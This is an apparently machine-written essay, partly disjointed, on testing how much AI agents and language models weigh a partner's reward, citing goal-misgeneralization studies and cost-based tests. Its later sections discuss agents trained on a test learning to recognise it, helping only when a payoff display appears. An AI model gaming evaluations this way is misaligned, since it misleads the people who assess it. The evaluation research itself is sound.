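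In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, repeating what it had done in training. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results.

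Showing an agent its rewards may not be enough either. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order. The agent kept following the new partner and losing points, although it could observe its own past rewards. It had probably learned to follow its partner because that had always worked, but an observer might have taken this for loyalty.

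The mice can fill up on the drink before the test and find that they want it less, without any further practice with the lever. A fixed kitchen policy may have no comparable way to learn that soup no longer earns a reward.

### Why retraining doesn't solve the problem

If a tester lets the agent keep training in the partner's kitchen until it learns the new payoffs, its final behaviour will show what the new training reward favours, but little about how much weight the agent gave its partner's points before. The agent will learn to stop helping if the new reward counts only its own points, and to help if the reward gives enough weight to its partner's points.

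Willis and colleagues first trained selfish agents, then continued the training while the agents shared more and more of their rewards. In one of their seven-player games, the group's average total was 295 when each agent kept 33 percent of its reward and 540 when it kept 29 percent. Keeping 29 percent instead of 33 raised the weight on each other player's reward from one third to 0.4 of the weight on the agent's own. The same agents went from cooperating poorly to cooperating well because their reward had changed. Willis and colleagues correctly treat the level of sharing at which this happens as a property of the game.

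A better approach is to vary the payoffs during the original training and show them to the agent. For example, a display could show the cost of helping and the points each cook will receive. These numbers would change from game to game, while w in the reward formula stayed the same. Testers could leave some combinations out of training and use them to test the agent with its policy fixed. An agent might train with costs of 2 and 10 and a gain of 20, then be tested with a cost of 5 and a gain of 12. It should help only if w is above 5/12, or about 0.42.

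Baker's agents are a partial precedent, since they received information about how their rewards were shared and could play under new sharing rules without retraining. That information described the weights themselves, whereas in the proposed design the weight stays fixed and only the payoffs change. Success in new combinations would show that the agent had learned to weigh its partner's points in a fairly general way. This approach cannot be applied to an agent that someone else has already trained without a payoff display. There may be no fact about which w such an agent would act on.

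### Points that a language model may not want

Language models can read a description of the payoffs, so they do not need retraining when a tester changes them. But a stated cost matters only if the model wants to keep its points. Suppose it gives each of its own points a weight of k and each of its partner's a weight of m. At a cost of 5 and a gain of 20, it helps when

20m − 5k > 0

The switching point therefore measures only the ratio m ÷ k. A model with an m of 0.1 and a k of 0.2 switches at the same point as one with an m of 0.5 and a k of 1. If a model gave its own points almost no weight, even a small weight on its partner's points would make it look extremely generous.

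Perrault and Wilder told models that each credit was worth about one dollar, and found that the models consistently preferred more credits to fewer when nothing else was at stake. This check is useful, but it shows only that k is above zero. A tester could also offer each model credits for doing a task it tends to avoid. If a model won't do even a little of that task for 100 credits, giving up 5 credits is hardly a sacrifice for it.

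Researchers could also extend Perrault and Wilder's idea of an invented currency to test the check itself. They would train several models to place the same value on their own credits but different, known values on their partner's, then see whether the cost schedule recovers those differences in a new setting.

A test can also let agents help without giving anything up, as in the simulated company that Yadav and colleagues built. To use that company as a test of care, researchers would need to remove the instruction to maximise the whole system's revenue, but keep the conditions that automate requests or answers. Even then, such help could show at most that w is positive, not how large it is.

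### Training for the test

If developers train agents to score well on one of these tests, the test may stop measuring what it was designed to measure. Biswas and colleagues raised agents' scores on their own measure of teamwork by adding it to the training reward.

A training bonus for helping in the partner's kitchen could invalidate the test. Suppose a developer adds 10 points of training reward whenever the agent gives up 5 points to help. The scoreboard still shows a sacrifice, but even a selfish agent now gains 5 points overall by helping. The agent could learn to help whenever it sees a payoff display and ignore its partner everywhere else.

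Testers can make this harder by keeping some layouts, costs and games private and replacing them regularly. They can also include situations where helping takes a different form, such as staying out of a partner's way or not making a soup the partner doesn't want. A trick learned for one test is a less likely explanation if the kitchen, Hanabi and berry tests all give an agent a w near 0.4 than if they give 0.9, 0 and 0.1.

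An agent trained to help may still care about its partner. But if a test was used in training, an agent that learned to value its partner's good and one that learned to recognise the test would both be expected to score well. Telling them apart requires evidence from situations that neither the agent nor its developer prepared for.
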